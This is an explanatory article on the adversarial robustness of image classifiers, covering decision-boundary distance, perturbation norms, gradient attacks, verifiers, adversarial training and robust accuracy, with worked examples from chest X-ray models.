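# Decision-boundary distance and model-level robustness: measuring how robust a single classification is

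## Classifiers, decision boundaries and adversarial attacks

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or an X-ray, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its robustness is its ability to assign the same class when the input changes slightly. People who rely on a classifier may want to know how robust it is over the inputs it is likely to receive, and also how robust one particular classification is. A measurement of the classifier's overall robustness may not show how robust that one classification is.

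Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, trained a small neural network to resist slight changes to its input. They used PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays labelled "pneumonia" or "normal". On unaltered test images, the network's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) was 83.68%. It fell to 73.85% when AutoAttack, a standard collection of attack programs, could change the brightness of every pixel by up to 4/255 of the full range.

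Suppose a physician runs a patient's X-ray through this model and gets the label "normal". From the 73.85%, she knows roughly how often the model labels an image correctly and keeps that label under attack. But she doesn't know whether this X-ray is one of the fragile ones, or whether a change of 5/255 would change a label that withstands 4/255. To find out, she needs the image's boundary distance, which is the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction.

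For some models, the general figure is enough to judge a single image. When Mouton and colleagues ran the same attack on a network they had trained in the ordinary way, its balanced accuracy on these X-rays fell to 0%. Every test image that the network labelled correctly had another within 4/255 of it that the network labelled wrongly, so the physician could safely assume the same of her image. If the figure were between 0% and 100%, she would have to test her image individually.

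### Scores and the decision boundary

A computer stores a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, and a colour image as a list with three numbers per pixel. A classifier is a function that takes such a list, x, and returns a score, called a logit, for each class. The prediction is the class with the highest logit. Many models also use softmax to convert the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, but this keeps them in the same order, so the prediction cannot change. If the X-ray model returns 2.1 for "pneumonia" and 0.4 for "normal", the prediction is "pneumonia", and the gap of 1.7 between the two highest scores is the logit margin.

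If an image's pixels change gradually until the two logits are equal, the image reaches the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the prediction switches from one class to another. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) defines the boundary as the points that the classifier is equally likely to assign to at least two classes. In a space with one axis per pixel value, each image is a point, and the boundary divides the space into regions, one or more for each class.

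The logit margin is zero on the decision boundary and positive everywhere else. How this margin, in units of score, relates to the distance from the boundary, in units of pixel change, depends on how quickly the scores change between the image and the boundary. An image with a margin of 1.7 may therefore be closer to the boundary than one with a margin of 0.5.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that an image classifier's decision boundary often lies very close to the input. For every sample they tried, on several networks, they could produce an image that looked almost the same to a person but that the network misclassified. They called these images adversarial examples. Medical classifiers have the same weakness, as Finlayson and colleagues showed by flipping the diagnoses of chest X-ray and dermatology models in this way (cited in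 *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, 2026).

The term "adversarial example" has two definitions. As Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, researchers often require that the model classify the original input correctly and the altered one wrongly, while some papers count any altered input that gets a different class from the original. Suppose a model wrongly labels an X-ray showing pneumonia as "normal". A small change that turns the label to "pneumonia" produces an adversarial example only under the second definition. Calculating robust accuracy, the usual figure for a whole model, requires the true labels. The physician does not have the true label, but she can still use boundary distance as defined above because it depends only on the model's own prediction.

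### Norms and the perturbation budget

A perturbation is the list of changes that turns one input into another. In an image of three pixels, for example, the perturbation (+8, −4, +1) makes the first pixel 8 brightness levels lighter, the second 4 levels darker and the third 1 level lighter. A norm expresses the size of a perturbation as a single number, and three norms are in common use.

| Norm | What it measures | Size of (+8, −4, +1) |
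|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | the sum of all changes, ignoring their signs | 8 + 4 + 1 = 13 |
| ℓ2 | the straight-line distance between the two images | √(64 + 16 + 1) = 9 |
| ℓ∞ | the largest single change | 8 |

If the second pixel became 8 levels darker instead of 4, the ℓ1 size would rise to 17 and the ℓ2 size to about 11.4. The ℓ∞ size would stay at 8.

An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Software usually divides these values by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1 and one level is 1/255. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the format discards any detail finer than one level. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation size that an evaluation allows. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, lets every value in the image rise or fall by up to 8 levels at once, so a value of 120 can become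 anything from 112 to 128. The three-pixel perturbation in the table is just within this budget.

The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models built to resist attack, also has an ℓ2 track for the same photographs, with a budget of 0.5. The two numbers are not comparable. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and a perturbation that moves all of them by 8/255 has an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An attacker with the ℓ2 budget could instead move a single value by 127 levels, far more than the 8 levels the ℓ∞ budget allows. A boundary distance or a robust accuracy is therefore close to meaningless unless its norm is given.

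Any such budget is based on the assumption that a change this small does not alter the true class. Carlini and colleagues accept that norm budgets do not match real attacks well, but argue that the budgets are precise enough to test, and that a model that fails even within them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks.

### Attacks as searches

An adversarial attack is a program that searches for an adversarial example. It cannot try every image within the budget. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph can take up to 17 levels within a budget of 8/255, which gives up to 17^3072 images, a number with 3,780 digits.

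Testing neighbours at random also works badly. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Perturbations found by a directed search were about one-sixteenth as large and reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%.

Hospital images suffer from blur and poor lighting more often than from attacks, so a directed search may not be the right test for them. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that a more practical measure is the probability that a random perturbation within the budget leaves the prediction correct. But random testing is poor at finding rare failures. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion cases, and a million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Boundary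 distance is a worst-case measure, since one bad direction is enough to make it small.

What directs the search is the gradient. During training, a loss function measures how badly the model's output fits the correct class. For each pixel, an attacker who has access to the model can compute whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower this loss, and how steeply. The list of these slopes is the gradient, and the computation is cheap. Goodfellow and colleagues built the simplest attack from it, the fast gradient sign method:

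x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Every pixel moves by the full budget, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss.

A linear model shows why small changes to many pixels can greatly change a classifier's score. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have an average magnitude of m. If each pixel value moves by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε × m × n. With ε = 8/255, m = 0.01 and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the rise is about 0.96. If the values move by the same amount in random directions, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is below 0.02 when the weights have equal magnitude. The ℓ∞ size of the perturbation is 8/255 in both cases. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

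The gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step can move in the wrong direction. Projected gradient descent, the central attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), takes many small steps instead. After each step, it recomputes the gradient and moves any pixel that has left the budget back to the edge. *Auto-ART* (2026) uses a typical setting of 100 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Four steps in a constant direction would reach the edge, so most of the 100 steps serve to correct the direction.

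A successful attack shows that the decision boundary lies within ε of the original image, and anybody can confirm this by running the model on the altered image and checking the label. The attack may not show how close the boundary is, because it may not find the smallest perturbation that changes the label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the fast gradient sign method was designed for speed and not for finding the smallest perturbation.

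A failed attack is much harder to interpret than a successful one. Either no adversarial example exists within the budget, or the attack was too weak to find one (*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, 2022). A common cause of weak attacks is gradient masking. Some defences make the gradient vanish or fill it with noise, which leaves the attack without a useful search direction but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. An attacker can still find them by working around the gradient, for instance with a different loss function.

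Weak attacks have repeatedly made defences look more robust than they are. Carlini and colleagues published guidelines in 2019 to prevent this, but *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports the same problem in 13 later defences. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* proposes planting an adversarial example within the perturbation budget and checking that the attack finds it. An attack that fails this test is certainly too weak, though one that passes may still miss other adversarial examples.

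A weak attack can only overstate a model's robustness. The X-ray model's 73.85% is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack could lower. Similarly, the smallest successful perturbation that an attack finds for an image is always at least as large as the true boundary distance.

### Verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that an input has no adversarial example within a given perturbation budget. If it succeeds, the model is locally robust at that input, meaning that no perturbation within the budget changes its prediction. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the usual set-up in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The verifier receives a network, an input image, a budget ε and a time limit. It returns a proof of local robustness, a counterexample or no answer.

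Most verifiers compute limits on the logits that hold for every image within the budget, instead of testing images one by one. Suppose the limits show that the "pneumonia" logit is at least 0.9 and the "normal" logit is at most 0.7. The order cannot reverse anywhere within the budget, so the proof is complete. If the limits overlap, the result is inconclusive because they may be too loose. The verifier then splits the problem into smaller cases and computes tighter limits for each. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, combines computing limits with splitting. To reflect the importance of correct proofs, the competition awarded 10 points for a correct result and deducted 150 points for an incorrect one.

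Proving that a classification is robust can take a lot of computation. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, studied ReLU networks, a common type built from additions, multiplications by constants and the function max(x, 0). They showed that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a budget is NP-complete, and that proving that none exists is coNP-complete. No known method stays fast on every such network as the networks grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This is a worst-case result, and many individual proofs are feasible, particularly for small networks.

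Marro and Lombardi also distinguish exact attacks from heuristic ones. An exact attack finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, so its failure proves that there is none, and it can serve as a verifier. The gradient attacks described above are heuristic.

### Adversarial training

Most models that do well on robustness tests do so because of adversarial training. At each step, the training program attacks the current network to produce altered images with a high loss, then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on those images. Mądry and colleagues write this as minimising, over the weights, the maximum loss over the allowed perturbations.

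In an early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits, adversarial training cut a network's error rate under the fast gradient sign method from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, and found an average loss of 7.59 percentage points for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The most robust of the 98 models in that group classified 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly and 75.28% under attack. So even this model classified about 18 in every 100 test images correctly only until an attack within the budget changed the result.

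## The distance from a single input to the decision boundary

A robustness test at 8/255 sorts images into those that withstand this budget and those that do not. Boundary distance gives each image a number of its own. It is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction:

d(x) = min ‖r‖, over all perturbations r for which the prediction at x + r differs from the prediction at x

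Here ‖r‖ is the size of the perturbation in the norm the evaluator has chosen. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) call d(x) the robustness of the classifier at x, and average it over many inputs to describe the classifier as a whole. Other papers call d(x) the input margin, the minimum distortion or the robust radius.

Boundary distance is also the largest budget at which the model is locally robust at x. No perturbation within a smaller budget reaches another class, but at least one within any larger budget does. Suppose the physician's X-ray keeps its label under every change of up to 4/255, but some change of 5/255 turns "normal" into "pneumonia". Its boundary distance then lies between 4/255 and 5/255. A verifier's proof at 4/255 would establish the lower limit, and a successful attack at 5/255 the upper one.

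Two classes have the same score exactly on the decision boundary, so the prediction there depends on how the software breaks ties. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses "inf" (infimum) instead of "min". The infimum is the lower limit of the sizes of successful perturbations, which they can approach arbitrarily closely even if none reaches it. If the boundary is 2 units away, a perturbation of size 2 may only produce a tie, but one of size 2.0001 can change the prediction.

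### Distance to misclassification and distance to a chosen class

Some papers measure the distance to the nearest input that the model gets wrong. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) defines local robustness as the size of the smallest perturbation after which the prediction differs from the true class. For a correctly classified input, this equals the boundary distance. For a misclassified input, it is zero, because the prediction is wrong without any perturbation.

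Another variant is the distance to one particular class. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, look for the smallest perturbation that produces an output of the attacker's choice, such as "speed limit sign" for an image of a stop sign. The distance to the decision boundary is the smallest of these distances over all the other classes.

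Suppose an X-ray model can answer "normal", "pneumonia" or "tuberculosis", and it labels an X-ray showing pneumonia as "normal". The smallest change that turns the label to "tuberculosis" is 3/255, and the smallest that turns it to "pneumonia" is 6/255. The boundary distance is then 3/255, the targeted distance to "pneumonia" is 6/255, and the distance to misclassification is 0 because the label is already wrong.

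Of these, only the distance to misclassification requires knowing the true diagnosis. In the rest of this section, "distance" means the boundary distance unless stated otherwise.

### The linear case

For a linear classifier with two classes, the distance has an exact formula. The model computes the score w·x + b, where x is the input, w contains one weight per input value, and b is a constant. It predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The boundary is the set of inputs with a score of zero, which is a straight line for two input values and a flat surface for more.

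A perturbation r changes the score by w·r. To reach the boundary, this change has to cancel the whole of w·x + b. The distance therefore depends on how much a perturbation of a given size ε can move the score:

- In ℓ∞, as in the earlier linear example, the score moves by up to ε times the sum of the weights' magnitudes.
- In ℓ1, the best use of the budget is to spend all of it on the value with the largest weight, so the score moves by up to ε times that weight's magnitude.
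- In ℓ2, the best direction is along w itself, and the score moves by up to ε times the ℓ2 length of w.

The multiplier of ε in each case is the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Setting ε‖w‖\* equal to the size of the score gives the distance:

d(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖\*

Take w = (3, 4), b = −10 and x = (4, 3). The score is 12 + 12 − 10 = 14.

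| Norm | Dual norm of w | Distance | Smallest perturbation | Point reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 14/5 = 2.8 | (−1.68, −2.24) | (2.32, 0.76) |
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 14/7 = 2 | (−2, −2) | (2, 1) |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 14/4 = 3.5 | (0, −3.5) | (4, −0.5) |

All three points have a score of exactly zero. The ℓ2 perturbation is a multiple of w, so it meets the boundary at a right angle. According to *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023), the smallest ℓ2 perturbation ends on the boundary and meets it at a right angle even when the boundary is curved. Scaling this perturbation down to 90% of its length should therefore leave the prediction unchanged. The ℓ∞ perturbation in the example does not meet the boundary at a right angle, because moving the first value as far as the second does not increase the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm.

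If the two inputs were brightness values, which cannot fall below zero, the ℓ1 perturbation in the table would be impossible because it leads to the point (4, −0.5). The smallest valid perturbation would lower the second value by 3 and the first by about 0.67, for a total of 3.67 instead of 3.5. The formula ignores the limits on pixel values, so it can understate the distance to the nearest valid image on the decision boundary.

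### Several classes and curved boundaries

With more than two classes, there is a boundary between each pair of classes that border each other, and *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) describes the full decision boundary as the union of these surfaces. The distance from an input is the distance to the nearest one. For a linear model that predicts class c, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute a distance for every other class k and take the smallest:

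d(x) = min over k of (score of c − score of k) / ‖w_c − w_k‖\*

The nearest boundary may not belong to the class with the second-highest score. Suppose a model scores a photograph 5 for "dog", 4 for "cat" and 3 for "horse". The gap between dog and cat is 1, and changing the input can close it by at most 0.5 per unit, so the cat boundary is 2 units away. The gap between dog and horse is 2, but changing the input can close it by up to 4 per unit, so the horse boundary is only 0.5 units away. Checking only the cat boundary would overestimate the distance to the nearest boundary fourfold.

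A neural network built from ReLUs is linear within each of many regions of the input space. Etmann and colleagues prove that the formula gives the exact ℓ2 distance for such a network when the linear region around the input extends at least as far as the nearest decision boundary. This condition usually fails in practice. They propose using the formula anyway, with the gradients of the scores at x in place of the weights, and call the result the linearized robustness. It requires one gradient per class, which takes little computation for ten classes but more for a thousand. They judged it a fairly realistic estimate of the distances that attack programs found on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

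### How the norm can reverse the order of two inputs

Changing the norm can reverse which of two inputs is closer to the decision boundary. Suppose input P lies an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 from a flat boundary whose perpendicular direction is (1, 0), and input Q lies an ℓ2 distance of 1.2 from another flat boundary whose perpendicular direction is (1, 1).

| Input | Distance in ℓ2 | Distance in ℓ∞ | Distance in ℓ1 |
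|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Q | 1.2 | 0.85 | 1.70 |

Moving P to its boundary requires changing its first coordinate by 1.0, and changing the second does not help. Changing both of Q's coordinates by 0.85 moves Q to its boundary. This change has an ℓ2 length of 1.2 but an ℓ∞ length of 0.85. P is therefore more fragile than Q in ℓ2 and ℓ1, but less fragile in ℓ∞.

Images leave much more room for such reversals because they have many more values. A perturbation's ℓ2 size is at least its ℓ∞ size and at most √n times its ℓ∞ size, where n is the number of values. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so √n is about 55. If the photograph's ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 0.5, its ℓ∞ distance can be anything from about 2.3/255 to 127.5/255, so it could fail the usual ℓ∞ test at 8/255 or pass it easily.

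An evaluator who wants the distance to the decision boundary in two norms should measure it separately in each. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) does this with two versions of the DeepFool attack, one for ℓ2 and one for ℓ∞.

### Distances measured around real images

A single distance describes only the nearest point of the boundary, and the boundary may be much farther from the image in all other directions. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, University of Tübingen, 2026) examines where the boundary lies in many directions around an image. The study used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly. It compared ordinary networks with networks of the same design that were adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

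In one experiment, researchers first searched for the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that caused each image to be misclassified. They then searched for the shortest one at a right angle to the first, then for the shortest at a right angle to both, and continued until they had 50 directions for each image. Every perturbed image had to stay within the valid range of pixel values. As with any attack of this kind, the measured distances are upper bounds on the true distances.

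The study reports the accuracy of one ordinary and one adversarially trained network at several perturbation lengths. Dividing each accuracy by the network's accuracy on unaltered images gives the number of the 100 images that kept their label:

| Perturbation length (ℓ2) | Ordinary network, first direction | Ordinary network, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, first direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
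|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

The first direction gives the estimated boundary distance. For the ordinary network, the median distance was between 0.1 and 0.25. Adversarial training raised it to between 0.5 and 1. The distances varied a lot from image to image. In the adversarially trained network, 12 images changed label within a distance of 0.25, while 3 kept their label beyond a distance of 2.

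The tenth direction is only moderately worse for an attacker than the first. In the ordinary network, 89 of the 100 images changed label within a distance of 0.25 along the tenth direction, and all 100 did within 0.5. Paiton and colleagues also tried 100 random directions between the ones they had found. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as they included more of the 50 directions. They conclude that the boundary runs close to an image across a large, continuous region, which contradicts the earlier idea that adversarial examples are isolated points.

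The study behind this conclusion does not count random directions in which the pixel values went out of range before the image reached the boundary. These made up as much as 60% of the random directions for the ordinary network and as much as 40% for the adversarially trained one.

Paiton and colleagues also measured curvature, which is how sharply the boundary bends near the image. They measured it at ten boundary points for each of 50 of the images. For this part, they replaced the ReLUs in the networks with a smooth function, because the method needs a boundary without corners. At every point, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. The ordinary network's boundary bent away on average, while the adversarially trained network's was much flatter. The linear formula should therefore be more accurate for adversarially trained networks, although they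 did not test this.

How a network was trained affected distance and curvature much more than its architecture did. The researchers repeated the measurements on a larger network, WideResNet-70-16, and found similar patterns. Trends were also largely the same on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, but the distances were much larger. An ℓ2 distance of 1 is therefore large for a CIFAR-10 photograph in an ordinary network but not unusual for an MNIST digit.

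### Confidence

People often treat the highest softmax probability as the model's confidence in its prediction. This confidence can change while the input's distance to the decision boundary stays the same, so high confidence does not necessarily mean that the input is far from the boundary.

The X-ray model from earlier gave scores of 2.1 for "pneumonia" and 0.4 for "normal", which softmax converts to 85% and 15%. Multiplying all of the model's scores by ten gives 21 and 4 and raises the confidence above 99.9999%. The two scores are still equal at the same inputs, so the boundary has not moved. In the linear formula, the score and the weights both grow tenfold, so the factor cancels and the distance stays the same.

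Rescaling also multiplies the logit margin by ten, so an evaluator who knew about the rescaling could correct for it, but no such correction works in general. *CÆNL* (2026) constructs two models that return identical scores for every unaltered example. One has narrow spikes in its function that let an arbitrarily small shift of the input change the prediction. The other has no spikes, and its boundary is 1/4 away from every example. An evaluator cannot tell the models apart from their scores on these examples alone.

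With a proven limit on how fast the scores change, an evaluator could use them to guarantee a minimum distance to the boundary. For example, if the gap between the top two scores provably never shrinks by more than 10 per unit of distance, a gap of 1.7 guarantees that the boundary with the runner-up is at least 0.17 away. *CÆNL*'s construction has no such limit, because its spikes get steeper as they narrow.

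An attacker may also want to lower the model's confidence without changing its prediction, which Papernot and colleagues list as a separate goal from misclassification. A perturbation that reduces the X-ray model's confidence from 85% to 55% does not cross the boundary or change the original image's distance from it. It could still cause harm if the hospital sends every prediction below 60% confidence to a specialist.

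### Correctness

A misclassified input can be far from the decision boundary. In the linear example, the point (4, 3) is an ℓ2 distance of 2.8 from the boundary. This distance is the same even if the point's true class is the other one and the model is wrong. In that case, correcting the prediction would take a perturbation of at least 2.8.

For the physician, a large distance means that small errors in the image, such as slight scanner noise, did not determine the label, but the label can still be wrong. If the model has learned to ignore the faint shadows of early pneumonia, it may place X-rays that show them deep inside the "normal" region.

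Some inputs have no correct class. Papernot and colleagues describe an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which a network classified an image of noise as a television with high confidence. Such an image still has a distance to the decision boundary, but the label "television" is wrong however large that distance is.

### Random noise

An input close to the boundary can still be very resistant to random noise. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at an ℓ2 distance d. Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount to every input value, with a standard deviation of σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can bring the input closer to it. This part is a single random number, and it has the same standard deviation, σ, however many values the image has. The prediction changes only if this number is greater than d. The probability that the prediction stays the same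 is therefore

Φ(d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

With d = 1 and σ = 0.5, the probability that the noise leaves the prediction unchanged is Φ(2), or 97.7%. For an image with 3,072 values, the typical ℓ2 length of the noise is 0.5 × √3,072, or nearly 28. Random noise about 28 times as long as the distance to the boundary therefore almost always leaves the prediction unchanged, while a perturbation aimed straight at the boundary changes it when barely longer than 1. This is because the noise is spread over 3,072 perpendicular directions, only one of which leads straight to the boundary.

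Noise with σ = 0.5 would push many pixels out of their valid range, but the risk depends only on the ratio d/σ. An image with a distance of 0.1, which is typical of the ordinary network in the Tübingen study, would have the same 2.3% risk under noise with σ = 0.05. This σ is about 13 brightness levels per value, enough to make the image look grainy.

The formula is exact for a flat boundary and a single neighbouring class. Noise crosses the boundary more often if the boundary bends towards the image on all sides, and less often if it bends away. Other nearby classes add more ways for the prediction to change. Randomised smoothing, a way of proving robustness, uses a similar relation in reverse, to derive a distance from the effect of noise.

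An evaluator can also measure the effect of noise directly. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes a simple measure that needs only the network's outputs and little computation. For a given amount of input noise, it suggests an upper limit that holds with high probability on the network's mean squared error over a data set.

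### When a larger distance is worse

A larger boundary distance is normally better, assuming the true class stays the same within that distance. If a perturbation within that distance turns a 3 into a 5, the prediction should change too. A model that still predicts "3" is excessively invariant, meaning it is insensitive to changes that affect the true class.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced this idea. It reports that one can arbitrarily change the class-specific content of almost any image without changing a network's activations. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, then looked for such changes within the perturbation limits of ordinary robustness tests. Classifiers trained to resist norm-bounded attacks were more vulnerable to these changes than undefended classifiers.

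In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) define ε\*(x) as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the true class of x, as people would judge it. If the distance from x to the decision boundary is greater than ε\*(x), people would put some image within that distance in another class, but the model still gives it the same label as x and is therefore wrong.

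The researchers tested this on MNIST. For each of 100 digits, a program looked through the images of other digits, rotated and shifted them slightly, and picked the one closest to the original. It then moved the original towards this image as far as an ℓ∞ budget allowed. One researcher also edited 50 digits by hand under the same kind of limit. Forty people then classified the results, mixed with unaltered digits. The researchers counted a class as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new one.

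| ℓ∞ budget | Class changed, automatic edits | Class changed, edits by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A version of the program that kept the number of altered pixels small changed the classification of 55 out of 100 digits. In half of those cases, altering 25 pixels or fewer was enough.

The researchers then tested a published model whose developers had proved that it classifies at least 87% of test digits correctly under every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.4. The boundary distance of those digits is therefore at least 0.4. On the 100 automatic edits at this budget, the model gave the digit's original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the 50 edits by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time, no better than guessing among ten digits. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the label will stay the same, and for most of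 the hand-edited digits the label should have changed.

On the automatic edits with a budget of 0.3 that had changed people's minds, a network without any defence agreed with the people 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. The comparison covers few images, since only about a fifth of the automatic edits succeeded at that budget. But the researchers also trained a series of networks with increasing budgets, and agreement with people fell as the budget rose.

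According to Tramèr and colleagues, such a model can score well on the standard test because the test set has regularities that do not hold for digits in general. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and a perturbation of 0.4 does not destroy this clue. A model that relies on it can appear both accurate and robust. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the models agree with people more often, though those trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

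Tramèr and colleagues argue that trying to solve the problem by training each image only up to ε\*(x) would leave the model too sensitive in other directions, because norms do not match human perception. They replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size was invisible. A model robust to every perturbation of that size would still label the pineapple image a goldfinch, while one with a smaller boundary distance might change its answer because of an invisible change. They also prove that constructing a distance measure that always matches human perception is as hard as classifying every image correctly, because with such a measure one could give each image the class of its nearest labelled example.

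The objection is weaker for colour photographs at the usual perturbation limits. A perturbation of 0.4 changes a pixel by 102 brightness levels, compared with 8 in the usual CIFAR-10 test. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and other work in which changes of 32/255 could turn an image of one class into another. Raising an image's distance from 2/255 to 8/255 is therefore very likely an improvement, but raising it to 32/255 may not be.

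No single cut-off applies to all images. In the Tübingen study, an ℓ2 change of 1.12 made a ship look like a car at first glance, but a horse was still clearly recognizable after a change of 1.2.

The same problem arises for text, but distance has to be defined differently. Words have no brightness to raise or lower, so a natural replacement for the norm is the number of edits, such as words inserted, deleted or replaced. In the sentence "The film was not good", deleting "not" is one edit, and it reverses the meaning. If a classifier labels the sentence "negative" and the decision boundary is two edits away, it will also label "The film was good" as negative. People can find such cases by editing text themselves. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which Kaushik and colleagues asked people to change the meaning of documents with as few edits as possible.

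## Robustness as a property of a whole model

A hospital choosing an X-ray model needs a robustness figure for the whole model, not for one patient's image. The strictest requirement would be local robustness at every input, meaning that no small change to any image could alter its label. No classifier that predicts more than one class can meet it, however small the perturbation budget.

### Why no classifier is robust at every input

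Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove this for inputs whose values can be any real number. The proof needs only two inputs with different predictions, and repeated halving is a simple way to carry it out:

1. Take an X-ray that the model labels "normal" and another that it labels "pneumonia", and blend them in every proportion. The blends form a straight line from one image to the other.
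2. Check the blend halfway along the line. Its label differs from that of at least one end image.
3. Keep the half of the line between the midpoint and that end image. Its two ends have different labels but are only half as far apart.
4. Repeat.

Two images are at most 1 apart in ℓ∞, so after ten halvings the endpoints are at most 1/1,024 apart, about a quarter of a brightness level. Enough halvings bring the endpoints within any given perturbation budget of each other. The model still classifies them differently, so it is not locally robust at either one.

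The argument requires an unbroken path of valid inputs between the two images. If the valid inputs formed two separate clusters, the decision boundary could run through the gap, and the model could be locally robust at every valid input for a small enough budget. The gaps between brightness levels in an 8-bit image are too small to help. Changing one pixel by one level at a time eventually turns the first X-ray into the second, and the label has to switch at one of these steps. For 8-bit images, the requirement therefore fails at every budget of 1/255 or more. A model that gives no answer near the boundary, like the one in *Playing it Safe* (2019), only replaces the switch between two classes with a switch between an answer and no answer.

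Izza and Marques-Silva illustrate the problem with a classifier trained on five numbers. It predicts one class below about 0.6946 and the other above it. All five training examples pass a robustness test at a budget of 0.005, because the nearest to the boundary, 0.7, is about 0.0054 away. But an input at the boundary fails at any budget. They conclude that certifying robustness is futile, and that tests on sampled inputs, such as those in the verification competition described earlier, produce false claims that models are robust.

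They are right about any claim that covers every input. But a verifier's proof at 0.7 covers only that input, and it correctly shows that no change of up to 0.005 alters the prediction there. A scanner also wouldn't produce most blends of two patients' X-rays, so a hospital may not care about failures among them. An evaluator can measure robustness over a chosen set of inputs, usually a test set.

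### Robust accuracy and the robustness curve

The usual summary is robust accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, define it as the fraction of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. One can also calculate it from distances. Let m(x) be the distance to misclassification, which is zero if the model already gets x wrong. The model withstands every perturbation of up to ε at x exactly when m(x) is greater than ε, so:

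robust accuracy at ε = share of test inputs with m(x) > ε

The robustness curve plots this share against ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition. The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy when ε is zero and never rises as ε grows.

Suppose a hospital tests a model on five X-rays whose ℓ∞ distances to misclassification are 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10 brightness levels. The model misclassifies the X-ray at distance 0 without any perturbation.

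| Budget, in levels | X-rays that withstand it | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to just under 1 | 4 | 80% |
| 1 to just under 3 | 3 | 60% |
| 3 to just under 6 | 2 | 40% |
| 6 to just under 10 | 1 | 20% |
| 10 or more | 0 | 0% |

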